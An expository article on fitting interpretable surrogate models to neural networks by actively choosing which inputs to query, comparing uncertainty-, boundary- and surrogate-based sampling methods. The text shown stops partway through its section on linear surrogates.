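# Active sampling for interpretable surrogates of neural networks: querying by uncertainty, disagreement and closeness to the decision boundary

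## Fitting a simple model to a network by asking the network for labels

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a patient's record, and returns a class, often with a probability for each possible class. It computes this output using thousands or millions of numerical weights, and reading them rarely reveals why a given patient was assigned to a given class. One remedy is to fit a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's answers and read that instead. The surrogate is usually a small decision tree, a rule list (an ordered series of if-then rules) or a sparse linear model, which adds up a handful of weighted features. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report general agreement that such models are comprehensible as long as they have a limited number of parameters, so a surrogate's size is normally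 capped, for example by setting a maximum number of leaves for a tree.

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik described TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a trained network. They treated this as an ordinary learning problem, except that the network can correctly label any input because the function to be learned is the network's own. Learning theory calls such a source of labels an oracle, and each request for a label a query. TREPAN uses only these labels, not the network's weights, so it also works on other opaque models, or black boxes. In active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, "oracle" can also mean a human annotator. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) uses the word only for a model, and with surrogates the oracle is always the network.

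People want surrogates mostly for checking a model before they rely on it. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) tested whether an extracted tree would expose a fault they had planted. They trained a random forest to predict whether breast cancer would recur within 24 months and left the time to recurrence among the inputs, which reveals the answer. The seven-node trees they extracted contained this feature in all ten repetitions, and in six it was the first split. They also studied neural networks that classified wines by origin, some of which performed well and others badly for no obvious reason. The feature "chlorides" appeared near the top of the extracted trees almost exactly when the network performed badly. Such conclusions about a model are reliable only to the extent that the tree agrees with it.

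### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity measures that agreement. Write f for the network, S for the surrogate and P for a probability distribution over inputs. Then

fidelity = Pr[S(x) = f(x)], with x drawn from P.

Fidelity is the probability that a surrogate's prediction matches the network's output f(x) on an input drawn from a given distribution. Accuracy uses the true label instead of f(x). Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the network on every patient over eighty and agrees on everyone else. Its fidelity is 0.98 in a population where 2% of patients are over eighty, but 0.40 in a nursing home where 60% are, even though neither model has changed. Such a change in the input distribution is called distribution shift. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes the same dependence on the distribution in a broader framework, which treats explanations in general as surrogates and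 fixes an input distribution before measuring any discrepancy.

A real case shows how far fidelity and accuracy can come apart. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, fitted decision trees to neural networks on 25 two-class data sets. On one of them, a software-engineering set of 320 cases, the network was right 68.3% of the time and the tree 69.1%, while the two agreed on 85.3% of cases. With only two classes, those three figures determine the rest. Per hundred cases, rounded:

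| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 61 | 7 |
| Network wrong | 8 | 24 |

The tree gives a different answer from the network in one case in seven, although its accuracy alone makes it look like a perfect stand-in. The 24 cases in the bottom right corner count towards fidelity because a good copy reproduces the network's mistakes, which an auditor wants to see.

A surrogate can also match its network closely and still be less accurate than the network. On heart-disease data, Craven and Shavlik's tree agreed with its network on 94.1% of test cases, but its accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the network. *Faithful to What?* (2025) gives a regression example, in which a linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicted medical costs (a score of 0.9186) but predicted the true costs less accurately than the network did.

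In practice, researchers estimate fidelity as the share of held-out inputs on which the two models agree. At a true fidelity of 0.9, a test set of 1,000 inputs gives a standard error of about one percentage point, so a smaller difference between two ways of choosing queries may be sampling error. Papers also define fidelity differently. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses the term for an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) on two-class problems and for mean squared error on regression, so its fidelity scores are not shares of agreement.

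### The query loop

The simplest way to fit a surrogate takes one pass. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes the steps for a local surrogate, which imitates the model only around a single input: sample points near the input, label them with the black box, optionally weight them by closeness to the input, and fit the surrogate. The black box has no influence on which points are sampled. Active methods work in a loop, using the labels obtained so far to help choose which points to label next.

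1. **Start set.** Draw a small number of inputs at random and label them with the network.
2. **Fit.** Train the surrogate on all labelled inputs, within its capacity limit.
3. **Score.** Give every candidate input a number that estimates how useful its label would be.
4. **Query.** Send the highest-scoring candidate, or a batch of them, to the network and add the answers to the labelled set.
5. **Refit.** Train the surrogate again on the enlarged set.
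6. **Stop** when the query budget runs out or when fidelity on a separate test sample levels off. Otherwise return to step 3.

Active methods differ almost entirely in step 3. The score may depend, for example, on the surrogate's uncertainty or on disagreement within a committee (several surrogates fitted to the same answers).

The query budget is the number of inputs the network may label, and it is easy to leave out the queries used for scoring and testing. If a score uses the network's own output, each candidate scored takes one query, whether or not it is added to the training set. The test sample in step 6 also takes queries, and it has to be separate because the inputs the loop picks no longer follow P. Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, describe this sample bias as a drawback of choosing which inputs to label. If the loop has favored hard cases, agreement on the queried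 inputs may well understate fidelity under P.

In pool-based sampling, the learner picks candidate inputs from a fixed, unlabelled collection. Ko (2016), in *Active Learning*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the learner has a small labelled set and a large pool, and chooses greedily from the pool by some measure of informativeness. Pools are often easy to find because the true labels are not needed. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the example of the large amount of DNA sequence that biologists have recorded but not yet characterised. In query synthesis, the learner constructs new inputs. TREPAN does this at each node of its tree, drawing a value for every feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path down to the node. In the 1995 experiments, it continued until it had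 at least 1,000 examples, including training inputs, for choosing the split.

TREPAN draws each feature of a synthetic query separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur in real data. A pool of real inputs avoids this risk. On a telephone-fault data set whose features depend on one another, Craven found that fidelity was 89.3% with synthetic queries and above 95% when the tree was trained only on the network's training inputs, relabelled by the network. Synthetic queries clearly helped in three of his other five classification tasks.

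The term "active sampling" can mislead in the tree-extraction work of Bastani and colleagues, where it means drawing new random points inside each tree node from a distribution fitted to the training data. The method does not use the surrogate's uncertainty or disagreement between surrogates to choose the points.

A scoring rule can be tested against random sampling, which replaces step 3 with a random draw from the pool or from an input distribution. The choice of distribution matters a good deal. When Craven drew TREPAN's queries uniformly over the whole input space instead of from a model of the data, fidelity fell considerably in three of six tasks, because the tree used its splits on regions with hardly any real cases. An active method that beats uniform sampling may therefore have beaten only a weak baseline.

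Training-set sampling, the other baseline, has no query loop. It runs the network over its own training inputs, replaces the true labels with the network's predictions and fits the surrogate once. Bastani and colleagues used it as a baseline, fitting the surrogate with CART (a standard tree-building algorithm). It is also common outside the active-learning literature. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026), for instance, fits a tree to a network's predictions on the training data, then reports fidelity and balanced accuracy separately on the test set. The method takes little compute and uses realistic inputs, but the size of the training set limits the number of labels. Also, if the network fits its training set perfectly, its predictions there match the original labels, so the surrogate is trained on the same data it would have had without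 the network.

Across the 25 data sets of Johansson and colleagues, the baseline trees agreed with their networks on 88.3% of test cases on average, ranging from 71.5% to 98.1%. Choosing queries more cleverly could barely improve agreement on the best of those sets. There is much more room for improvement on the worst, but the averages are not enough to tell how much of the shortfall comes from too few labels and how much from trees that could not match the network with any number of them.

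### How a network differs from a human annotator

Most query rules come from active learning, where a person supplies the labels and each one takes time or money to get. Four things change when a network supplies the labels instead.

A trained classifier with fixed weights assigns the same label to the same input every time, so querying an input twice gains nothing, and a mismatch between the surrogate and the network is never due to labeling error. Human labels do contain errors, and a sampling rule that seeks out difficult cases may collect a disproportionate share of those errors.

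The network's answers often include probabilities, while an annotator who writes "high risk" gives only one of two labels. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for high risk both correspond to that label, but 0.51 also indicates that the network might have given a slightly different patient the other label.

A network can label any input, including one the learner has made up. *Active Learning Surveys & Benchmarks* (2018) reports that this approach, called query synthesis, largely faded from active learning with human annotators because a learner without a good model of the data produces examples that look like noise, which people cannot label. A network can label them, but the labels may describe a region of the input space that nobody cares about, as happened with Craven's uniform queries.

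Many theoretical results in active learning assume that some model in the learner's class fits the labels exactly. This assumption usually fails when the learner is a small surrogate for a neural network. A tree with fifteen splits, for example, usually cannot match the network closely, so after enough queries the remaining disagreement between the two is due to the tree's size, and more labels cannot remove it.

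Network labels also tend to be quick and inexpensive to obtain, which weakens the case for choosing queries carefully. If a million queries take a few minutes, a million random ones may be enough. Bastani and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and with enough random points in each node, their extracted tree converges to the tree that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. That tree is the best the procedure can do, but it can still be far from the network. Careful selection matters most when the network is slow or when access to it is paid or rate-limited.

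### The best case for choosing queries

A textbook example shows how much it can help to choose which inputs to query. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the network returns class 0 below some unknown threshold θ and class 1 from θ upwards. The surrogate is also a single threshold. After any set of queries, θ must lie between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, so the length of that interval measures the remaining uncertainty about θ.

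With n random queries, the chance that none falls within a distance s to the right of θ is (1 − s)ⁿ, provided there is that much room on the right. The same holds on the left. Adding up the expected distances to the nearest query on each side gives an expected interval of

[2 − θⁿ⁺¹ − (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺¹] / (n + 1).

For ten queries and a threshold near the middle, this comes to about 2/11, or 0.18. Bisection narrows the interval much faster by querying its midpoint each time, starting at 0.5. If the answer is class 1, θ is at or below 0.5 and the next query is 0.25; otherwise the next query is 0.75. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers leave a width of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Random sampling would need some 2,000 queries to match that. Mohri gives the general result that locating θ within ε takes a passive learner a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, and an active learner a number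 proportional to log(1/ε).

The gain looks smaller when measured as fidelity. If the surrogate's threshold is at the midpoint of the remaining interval and P is uniform, then after ten random queries the surrogate and the network disagree, on average, on about a quarter of the interval's length, so fidelity is already around 0.955. Ten bisection queries give a fidelity above 0.999. Bisection therefore reduces uncertainty about θ nearly two-hundredfold but raises fidelity by less than five percentage points. After a hundred random queries, fidelity could rise by only about another half a point.

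The example also depends on the class changing exactly once. Suppose instead that the network returns class 1 only inside a strip of width 0.01 at an unknown position. Ten queries have about a one in ten chance of hitting the strip, wherever they are placed. Until one does, every query returns class 0 and bisection has no way to choose a side. Mohri follows the threshold example with a negative result for the case where no model under consideration fits the labels exactly, and small trees can almost never fit a large network's labels exactly.

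## Choosing queries near the network's decision boundary

With several features, the single threshold of the bisection example becomes a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network's predicted class changes. It is typically a curve for two features and a surface for three. The network gives the same class to whole neighbourhoods of inputs far from the boundary, so one label there is usually enough to infer the labels of the inputs around it. The reason to spend the query budget near the boundary is that two very similar patients can fall into different classes there, and a surrogate needs labels from both sides to place a split correctly.

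The learner first has to find the boundary. If the network returns class probabilities, these roughly indicate how close an input is to the boundary. If it returns only a class, the learner can still approach the boundary by comparing the labels of different inputs.

### Scoring inputs by the network's uncertainty

Active learning has three standard scores that turn class probabilities into a measure of uncertainty. Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, set out all three before choosing one for their own method. Write p₁ for the highest class probability and p₂ for the second highest. Then

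- least confidence = 1 − p₁
- entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over all classes
- margin = p₁ − p₂

High values of least confidence and entropy mean uncertainty, whereas for the margin it is low values that do. (Ghose and Ravindran use 1 minus the margin, so that all three scores point the same way.)

Suppose a network sorts patients into low, medium and high risk, and gives one patient the probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Least confidence is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.359 + 0.150 = 0.856, compared with a maximum of log 3, or 1.099, for three equally likely classes. The margin is 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. A second patient shows how the scores can disagree:

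| Network's output | Least confidence | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.25 |

The first patient is almost on the boundary between low and medium risk, but only the margin ranks that patient first. Entropy ranks the second patient first because the probability is spread more evenly across the classes, even though the leading class is well ahead of the other two. Least confidence uses only the top class's probability, which is the same for both patients, so it ranks them equally.

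Ghose and Ravindran chose the margin largely for this reason. Entropy reaches its maximum only where all classes are equally likely, and one of their data sets has 26 classes, the letters of the alphabet. If the network splits its probability evenly between two letters, the input lies exactly on a boundary, but its entropy is log 2, only about a fifth of the maximum of log 26. They add that no score is best in general. With two classes, the choice makes no difference, because all three scores depend only on p₁ and rank the inputs identically.

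However, none of these scores measures distance to the boundary. In a network with a single input feature x, for example, the probability of class 1 might follow the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − θ))), where θ is the threshold and k sets the steepness. At a distance d from θ, the margin is tanh(kd/2). For d = 0.1, this gives 0.46 if k is 10 and 0.9999 if k is 100. Both inputs are equally close to the boundary, but the steep network assigns almost all the probability to one class. A real network can be steep in one region and gentle in another. Choosing by margin then draws queries towards the gentle stretches of the boundary and may leave out the steep ones.

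### Finding the boundary from class labels alone

Some networks return a class and nothing else. Two inputs with different labels are then enough to find a point on the boundary, because the class must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The procedure is the bisection of the threshold example, applied to that line:

1. Take an input a and an input b to which the network gives different classes.
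2. Query the midpoint, (a + b)/2.
3. If the midpoint has the same class as a, let it replace a. Otherwise let it replace b.
4. Repeat until a and b are as close together as required.

The two ends have different labels after every step, so the boundary always passes between them. This also holds with more than two classes, because a midpoint that belongs to a third class replaces b and still differs from a. Each query halves the gap. Suppose the network puts a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 at low risk and a 72-year-old with a blood pressure of 184 at high risk. The first query is a 56-year-old with a blood pressure of 152. If the answer is high risk, the next is a 48-year-old with a blood pressure of 136. After five queries, the two ends are one year and two units of blood pressure apart. In general, shrinking a gap of length D to ε takes about log₂(D/ε) queries.

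Starting with one input from each class avoids the problem with the narrow strip, where ten queries could easily miss class 1. But if the line between the two inputs leaves the high-risk region and enters it again, bisection finds only one of the crossings and doesn't reveal the others. Bisection also needs features that have midpoints, which blood groups don't. Even with numerical features, the midpoint between two real patients may be a combination of values that no patient has.

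The larger difficulty is that the number of points needed to describe a whole boundary grows rapidly with the number of features. A straight boundary across a unit square needs about ten points spaced 0.1 apart. With ten features, a flat boundary across the unit cube needs about 10⁹ at the same spacing. Mapping the full boundary is therefore realistic only for very few features, and studies that attempt it keep to that case. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) deals with two dimensions. One of the methods it uses for comparison fits a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, to an initial random set of labelled points. The method then groups points on the predicted boundary into clusters, queries the point nearest the centre of each cluster, and refits the machine.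 The clustering spreads the queries along the boundary. After 15 rounds in the example shown, the predicted boundary was closer to the true one than at the start.

With more features, a method can cover only the parts of the boundary that lie near real cases. The obvious way to find those parts is to start from the training data.

### ALPA: artificial points around uncertain training cases

The idea came into rule extraction through support vector machines. *Decompositional rule extraction from support vector machines by active learning* (Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel, 2009) introduced ALBA, a method that is "decompositional" because it uses the model's internal structure to extract rules. This is convenient with a support vector machine because its boundary depends only on the support vectors, a subset of the training points, many of which lie close to the boundary. A neural network does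 not provide such a list of points.

Junqué de Fortuny and Martens removed the dependence on the model's internals in *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015). "Pedagogical" methods treat the model purely as an oracle. Their method, ALPA, needs only the black box's answers and a confidence score for each, so it works on neural networks as well as support vector machines. ALPA generates artificial points around the training points on which the black box has low confidence, has the black box label the new points, and gives the enlarged data set to any standard tree or rule learner.

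Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction for Learning Interpretable Models*, reimplemented the step that generates the points and describe it in detail. With the labelling and fitting added, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Score all N training points with the black box and keep the 20% with the most uncertain predictions.
2. For each of these, find the nearest neighbour to which the black box gives a different class.
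3. Sort the resulting pairs by distance, closest pair first.
4. Create a new point on the line connecting each pair, and repeat this until there are L new points.
5. Label the new points with the black box and add them to the training data.
6. Fit a decision tree or a rule list to the result.

Cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest) sets L between zero and 2.5 times N. With 400 training points, there are 80 uncertain points and at most 1,000 new ones, or about a dozen for each pair. Scoring the training points takes another 400 queries.

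Suppose the black box narrowly classifies a 61-year-old patient as low risk, and the nearest patient it classifies as high risk is 65. A new point a quarter of the way along the line between them has an age of 62, and every other feature also shifts by a quarter of the difference. The line must cross the decision boundary because its two ends have different predicted classes. The new points fall on either side of the crossing, so the tree can use their labels to place its split roughly at the boundary. When the two patients are similar, the artificial patients between them should also be fairly realistic, which is an advantage over TREPAN's approach of drawing each feature separately.

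Like bisection, ALPA uses the line between two oppositely labelled inputs, but it does not use the answer to one query to place the next. It is also not a full query loop, because the tree may influence how many points ALPA creates, through the cross-validation, but not where they go. Even if the tree already matches the black box perfectly along one stretch of the boundary, that stretch still gets its share of the new labels.

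Junqué de Fortuny and Martens tested ALPA on 25 data sets of varying size and dimensionality, extracting both trees and rules from neural networks, support vector machines and random forests. They report that it performed significantly better than traditional rule induction techniques in both accuracy and fidelity. This evidence is valuable here because it covers actual networks and many data sets. Arzamasov and colleagues tabulate 21 earlier extraction methods and match only ALPA with a generator aimed at the boundary. They describe a method from 1999 as doing almost the opposite.

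ALPA's advantage over ordinary rule induction is hard to interpret, though, because its trees differ from ordinary ones in several ways. They are trained on more points, the labels come from the black box, and the added points lie near the boundary. The comparison does not show which of these differences caused the improvement. Arzamasov and colleagues also point out that ALPA's evaluation kept the extracted models about as large as the baseline models but did not control the size of the baseline models. They count it among the many studies without a carefully tuned baseline. Almost any kind of extra data can easily improve on an untuned tree that overfits a small data set.

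Few papers have followed up on this approach. *Active learning-based rule extraction for regression* extends it to models that predict a number and so have no class boundary to sample near. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) used plain CART to extract rules and left active-learning-based extraction to future research.

### How ALPA's points compare with other artificial points

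The 2021 study by Arzamasov and colleagues comes closest to an independent test. Their framework, PRELIM, trains a black box on a small data set, generates new points by one of many methods, labels them with the black box, and fits a small model to the old and new points combined. Only the generator changes between runs, so the results can be compared directly.

They used 30 two-class data sets with continuous features. From each, they drew a training set of 100 or 400 points, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 25 splits, which makes 750 runs for each combination of methods. The black boxes were random forests and boosted trees. The surrogates included three kinds of decision tree: one with at most eight leaves, one whose number of leaves they tuned by cross-validation, and one with almost no limit on its size. They allowed a tuned tree fitted with artificial points no more leaves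 than the tuned tree fitted without them. In this comparison, the baseline was a tree fitted to the original training points alone.

For the nearly unlimited trees, almost all generators improved accuracy. With limited or tuned leaf counts and 400 training points, the generators split into those that helped and those that tended to leave the tree worse than the baseline:

| Generator | How it makes a new point | New points at N = 400 | Limited or tuned trees |
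|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (KDE) | Random noise around a training point, all features together | 99,600 | Better |
| KDEB | Uniform draw from a ball around a training point | 99,600 | Better |
| MUNGE | Random changes to some features, scaled by the distance to the nearest neighbour | 99,600 | Better |
| SMOTE | Between a training point and one of its five nearest neighbours | 99,600 | Better |
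| ALPA's | Between an uncertain point and its nearest neighbour of the other predicted class | At most 1,000 | Tended to be worse |
| Separate kernel density (KDEM) | Each feature drawn separately from its own estimated distribution | 99,600 | Tended to be worse |
| Normal | Each feature drawn separately from a bell curve | 99,600 | Tended to be worse |
| Uniform | Each feature drawn evenly between its minimum and maximum | 99,600 | Tended to be worse |

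A generator that samples from the regions defined by a forest's rules also tended to do worse, as did ADASYN, a relative of SMOTE.

Kernel density estimation was the most consistent choice. With boosted trees as the black box and 400 training points, the eight-leaf tree was more accurate than its baseline in 527 of the 750 runs and less accurate in 219. Across both kinds of black box, both training-set sizes and both kinds of restricted tree, kernel density estimation closed 17% to 41% of the accuracy gap between the baseline tree and the black box.

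Arzamasov and colleagues give two reasons why so many generators failed on the restricted trees. Limiting or tuning the leaves makes the baseline more accurate, which leaves less room for improvement, and some generators improve a surrogate only if it has many rules. The second reason is a particular concern for boundary points, because a small tree may use up its few splits on one stretch of the boundary. With 400 original points and 1,000 new ones, ALPA's generator would supply more than two thirds of the training set.

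SMOTE offers the most direct comparison with ALPA, because both place new points between neighbours. SMOTE pairs every training point with a near neighbour of any class, while ALPA starts from only the most uncertain fifth and pairs points across the boundary. In PRELIM's experiments, SMOTE helped and ALPA's generator did not, but SMOTE also supplied about a hundred times as many points, and about four hundred times as many when there were 100 training points. PRELIM has no run in which both generators produced the same number of points, so its results can't show whether ALPA did worse because it concentrated on the boundary.

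Realistic combinations of features seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of points. Uniform sampling made 99,600 points and still tended to lower accuracy, as did the generators that draw each feature separately. Arzamasov and colleagues also used the black box to label real points whose true labels they had set aside. There were at most 9,600 of these at the larger training size, yet trees fitted with them tended to be more accurate than trees fitted with ten times as many kernel-density points. ALPA's points should be reasonably realistic in this respect, so it remains unclear whether their small number or their location was the problem.

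The usefulness of boundary points may also depend on the black box. Forests and boosted trees change their probabilities in jumps, and their boundaries consist of steps parallel to the axes, like those of a decision tree. A neural network's boundary can slant or curve, and a small tree has to approximate it with steps. Boundary points could be more useful for networks because they show where the steps should go, or less useful because eight leaves allow so few steps. PRELIM did not include networks, so its results don't show which is the case.

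PRELIM was mainly meant to produce more accurate small models, and the finding about the weak generators concerns accuracy on true labels. On that measure, boundary points look less useful than they would in a test of fidelity. Suppose a two-class network has calibrated probabilities, so that about 55% of the inputs given 0.55 for class 1 really belong to class 1. If the surrogate answers class 0 for such an input, it loses a full point of fidelity, but its chance of being right falls only from 0.55 to 0.45, an expected accuracy loss of 0.10. In general, the expected loss of accuracy equals the margin, which is smallest where boundary queries are placed. A surrogate could therefore follow the boundary much more closely and hardly gain any accuracy.

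Arzamasov and colleagues did measure fidelity for trees. They report that kernel density estimation, KDEB, MUNGE and SMOTE improved it for the limited and tuned trees and barely changed the number of leaves. They don't name ALPA's generator among those that helped. However, their baseline differs from training-set sampling because the baseline tree learned from the true labels. The original points also kept their true labels when artificial points were added.

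ALPA's own developers obtained a favourable result for it on models that included networks. An outside group obtained an unfavourable one, but used no networks and gave ALPA far fewer points than its rivals. The outside comparison controls better for the size of the surrogate, which matters a great deal when the surrogate has to stay readable. It gives good reason to doubt that boundary points routinely help an eight-leaf tree, but it is much weaker evidence about how they affect fidelity to a network.

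### Learning how many uncertain points to include

ALPA places new points near the boundary by design, whereas Ghose and Ravindran use an optimiser to find the mix of certain and uncertain points that produces the best small model.

Their starting point is that the usual training algorithms do not find the best model of a given size. A decision tree of depth five can have up to 32 leaves, but CART chooses one split at a time without looking further ahead, and it rarely ends up with a full tree. A different selection of training points can steer the same algorithm to a better tree of the same depth. In an earlier method, the selection came from an unrestricted decision tree, whose smallest leaves tend to crowd around class boundaries. Ghose and Ravindran replaced that tree with the uncertainty scores of any model that returns probabilities, which they call the oracle:

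1. Train the oracle on the training set, calibrate it, and compute 1 minus the margin for every training point. This happens only once.
2. Choose a distribution over uncertainty scores between 0 and 1, a sample size between 1,000 and 10,000, and the share of the sample to draw from the original data without regard to uncertainty.
3. Draw a sample of training points accordingly, train the small model on it, and measure its accuracy on a separate validation set.
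4. Pass the result to an optimiser, which proposes new settings, and return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, take the settings with the best validation score, train the final model and test it.

The distribution in step 2 is a mixture of Beta curves. A Beta curve can concentrate its weight at either end of the interval from 0 to 1 or in the middle, so a mixture can take almost any shape. Five parameters control the mixture, and the sample size and the share of ordinary data bring the total to seven, regardless of the number of features. The optimiser had 3,000 rounds for decision trees, so the method trains the small model thousands of times, but it queries the oracle only once per training point.

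Ghose and Ravindran found that a sample made up almost entirely of highly uncertain points was not optimal, although the optimiser was free to choose one. With a calibrated random forest as the oracle, the distributions that produced the larger improvements also included points about which the forest was fairly certain. Similarly, the earlier method sampled mostly close to the original data distribution or close to the class boundaries. In both cases, the small model apparently needed ordinary cases to learn the overall layout and boundary cases to place the splits.

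The gains were large but very uneven. On a two-dimensional demonstration data set, a tree of depth five had an F1 score of 0.64 with normal training and 0.74 with the method. The boosted-tree oracle scored 0.82. In the main experiments, on 13 real data sets, the F1 score of a linear model with ten features improved by 70% on the Higgs particle-physics data but only 0.3% on a data set of phishing websites. The improvement often shrank as the interpretable model got larger. On a three-class data set called senseit_sei, F1 improved by 161% for a linear model with one feature and by 3% for one with fifteen.

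These percentages are relative to the score of a model trained on the original distribution, which could be very low. On the Higgs data, the oracle reached an F1 of 0.71. If the linear model that improved by 70% did no better than the oracle, its baseline scored below 0.42, which is poor for a task with two classes. Ghose and Ravindran also set the smallest possible improvement to zero, on the grounds that the method can always fall back on the original distribution. Any run that made the model worse on the test set would therefore count as no change, which raises the averages.

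The comparison with the earlier tree-based method is more informative about uncertainty scores themselves. The better of two oracles, a forest or a boosted model, beat the earlier method in 88.8% of cases for linear surrogates but in only 63.5% for decision trees. Taking the better of two also gives the new method some advantage by chance. For decision trees, the most common surrogates, the network-style uncertainty score may add little to what a plain decision tree already shows about the boundary.

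These results are hard to use here mainly because the small models were not surrogates in the strict sense. The oracle supplied the uncertainty scores, but each training point kept its true label, and Ghose and Ravindran measure how accurately the small models predict true labels, not their fidelity to the oracle. None of the main experiments used a neural network as the oracle, although the method allows it. Later versions of the work, titled *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles*, also aim to improve a small model's accuracy.

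The method could easily be adapted to maximise fidelity by replacing the true labels with the network's answers in both the training sample and the validation set. The optimiser would then search for the mix of points that gives the highest fidelity. That mix might well contain more uncertain points, because true labels near the boundary are nearly random and the network's are not. The finding that uncertain points alone are not optimal could still hold, since a small tree also has to get the rest of the input space right, but Ghose and Ravindran did not test it for fidelity.

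## Choosing queries where the surrogate is uncertain

The boundary rules score inputs only by the network's behaviour, so they keep selecting queries near parts of the boundary that the surrogate already reproduces. Scoring inputs by the surrogate's uncertainty avoids this, because the score is high where the labels collected so far do not determine the surrogate's prediction, and it falls as labels accumulate. The score can be computed from the surrogate without querying the network.

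### What a surrogate can be uncertain about

In a decision tree, the obvious measure is the mix of classes in a leaf. A leaf with six high-risk and four low-risk patients gives high risk a probability of 0.6, and the margin or entropy of those proportions can serve as the score. But proportions leave out how many labels they rest on. Suppose that, before any labels arrive, every share of high-risk answers in a leaf is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a standard deviation for the share after the labels come in:

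| Labels in the leaf | Share of high risk | Standard deviation of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 high, 0 low | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 6 high, 4 low | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 600 high, 400 low | 0.60 | 0.015 |

Entropy ranks the two mixed leaves equally and the pure leaf last, although the pure leaf has only three labels and the largest standard deviation.

More queries shrink the standard deviation but not the mix of labels. The network's labels are free of noise, so the leaf with 1,000 labels must contain part of the decision boundary, and only another split can separate the two sides. If the tree has reached its maximum number of leaves, further queries there can help only by moving an existing split. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data can remove it and aleatoric otherwise. Aleatoric uncertainty is mostly noise when people supply the labels, but with a surrogate it comes from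 the capacity limit. A rule that always queries the most mixed leaf may use the whole query budget on aleatoric uncertainty.

*Active Sampling for Learning Interpretable Surrogate Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah and Morik, 2020) applies active sampling to surrogates of a whole model, mainly decision trees. The method builds the training set in rounds, guided by the black box's predictions, and handles both regression and classification. Saadallah and Morik report that it was more robust than traditional ways of fitting surrogates on several real data sets.

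The mathematics is much simpler for linear surrogates, and four methods use it, or something close to it, to explain single predictions. All build on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME fits a linear model to randomly changed copies of one input, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the explanation. For a photograph, the features are patches of the image, each visible or hidden.

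A Bayesian version of this linear model replaces the single estimate of its coefficients with a probability distribution, called the posterior. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the posterior, the surrogate's prediction at an input x has variance xᵀΣx. This variance is large when x points in a direction that earlier queries have barely covered.

A Gaussian process is a more flexible model that predicts from an input's similarity to inputs that already have labels. Its variance is close to zero at a labelled input and grows with distance from it, at a rate set by the length scale, ℓ. With a common choice of similarity function and one labelled input, the variance at distance r is 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²), as a fraction of its value before any labels. At r = 0.5, this is 0.22 if ℓ is 1 and 0.98 if ℓ is 0.25. A Gaussian process is harder to read than a short linear formula, so it is better suited to choosing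 queries than to serving as the final explanation.

### What one query can teach a linear surrogate

Suppose the surrogate treats each answer from the network as xᵀw plus random noise with variance σ², where w holds the unknown coefficients. A label at x adds xxᵀ/σ² to the inverse of Σ. The entropy of a Gaussian posterior is half the logarithm of the determinant of Σ, plus a constant. Subtracting the entropy after the query from the entropy before it gives the expected information gain:

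gain(x) = ½ ln(1 + xᵀΣx/σ²)

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Take two features, with Σ equal to the identity matrix and σ² = 1. A first query at (1, 0) has xᵀΣx = 1, so it gains ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats. It also halves the variance of the first coefficient and leaves the second as it was. The possible second queries then compare as follows:

| Second query | xᵀΣx | Gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
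| (1, 0) again | 0.50 | 0.203 |
| (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two features | 0.75 | 0.280 |
| (0, 1), at a right angle to the first | 1.00 | 0.347 |

The rule chooses (0, 1). In general, it spreads queries over directions that earlier queries have missed, which random sampling does only on average.

The formula gives the repeated query a value of 0.203, more than half that of the first query, even though querying a fixed network twice at the same input gains nothing. This happens because the model treats the network's departures from a straight line as noise that repetition averages away, when they are actually the same every time.

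The formula also doesn't contain the network's answers. With a fixed σ², the gain depends only on which inputs are queried, so one could list all the queries before the network labels any of them. This is convenient if the network accepts large batches, and statisticians have long planned experiments this way, under the name D-optimal design. But the network's answers then can't influence which inputs are queried, even when a linear model is badly wrong.

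A small example shows the damage this can do. Let the input be one number u between −1 and 1, and let the surrogate be a line with an intercept and a slope, so x = (1, u). If we start again with Σ equal to the identity matrix and σ² = 1, the gain is highest at the two ends. After a query at u = 1, the best next query is u = −1. After both, Σ is a third of the identity matrix and the ends are again the best choices, so every later query also falls at an end.

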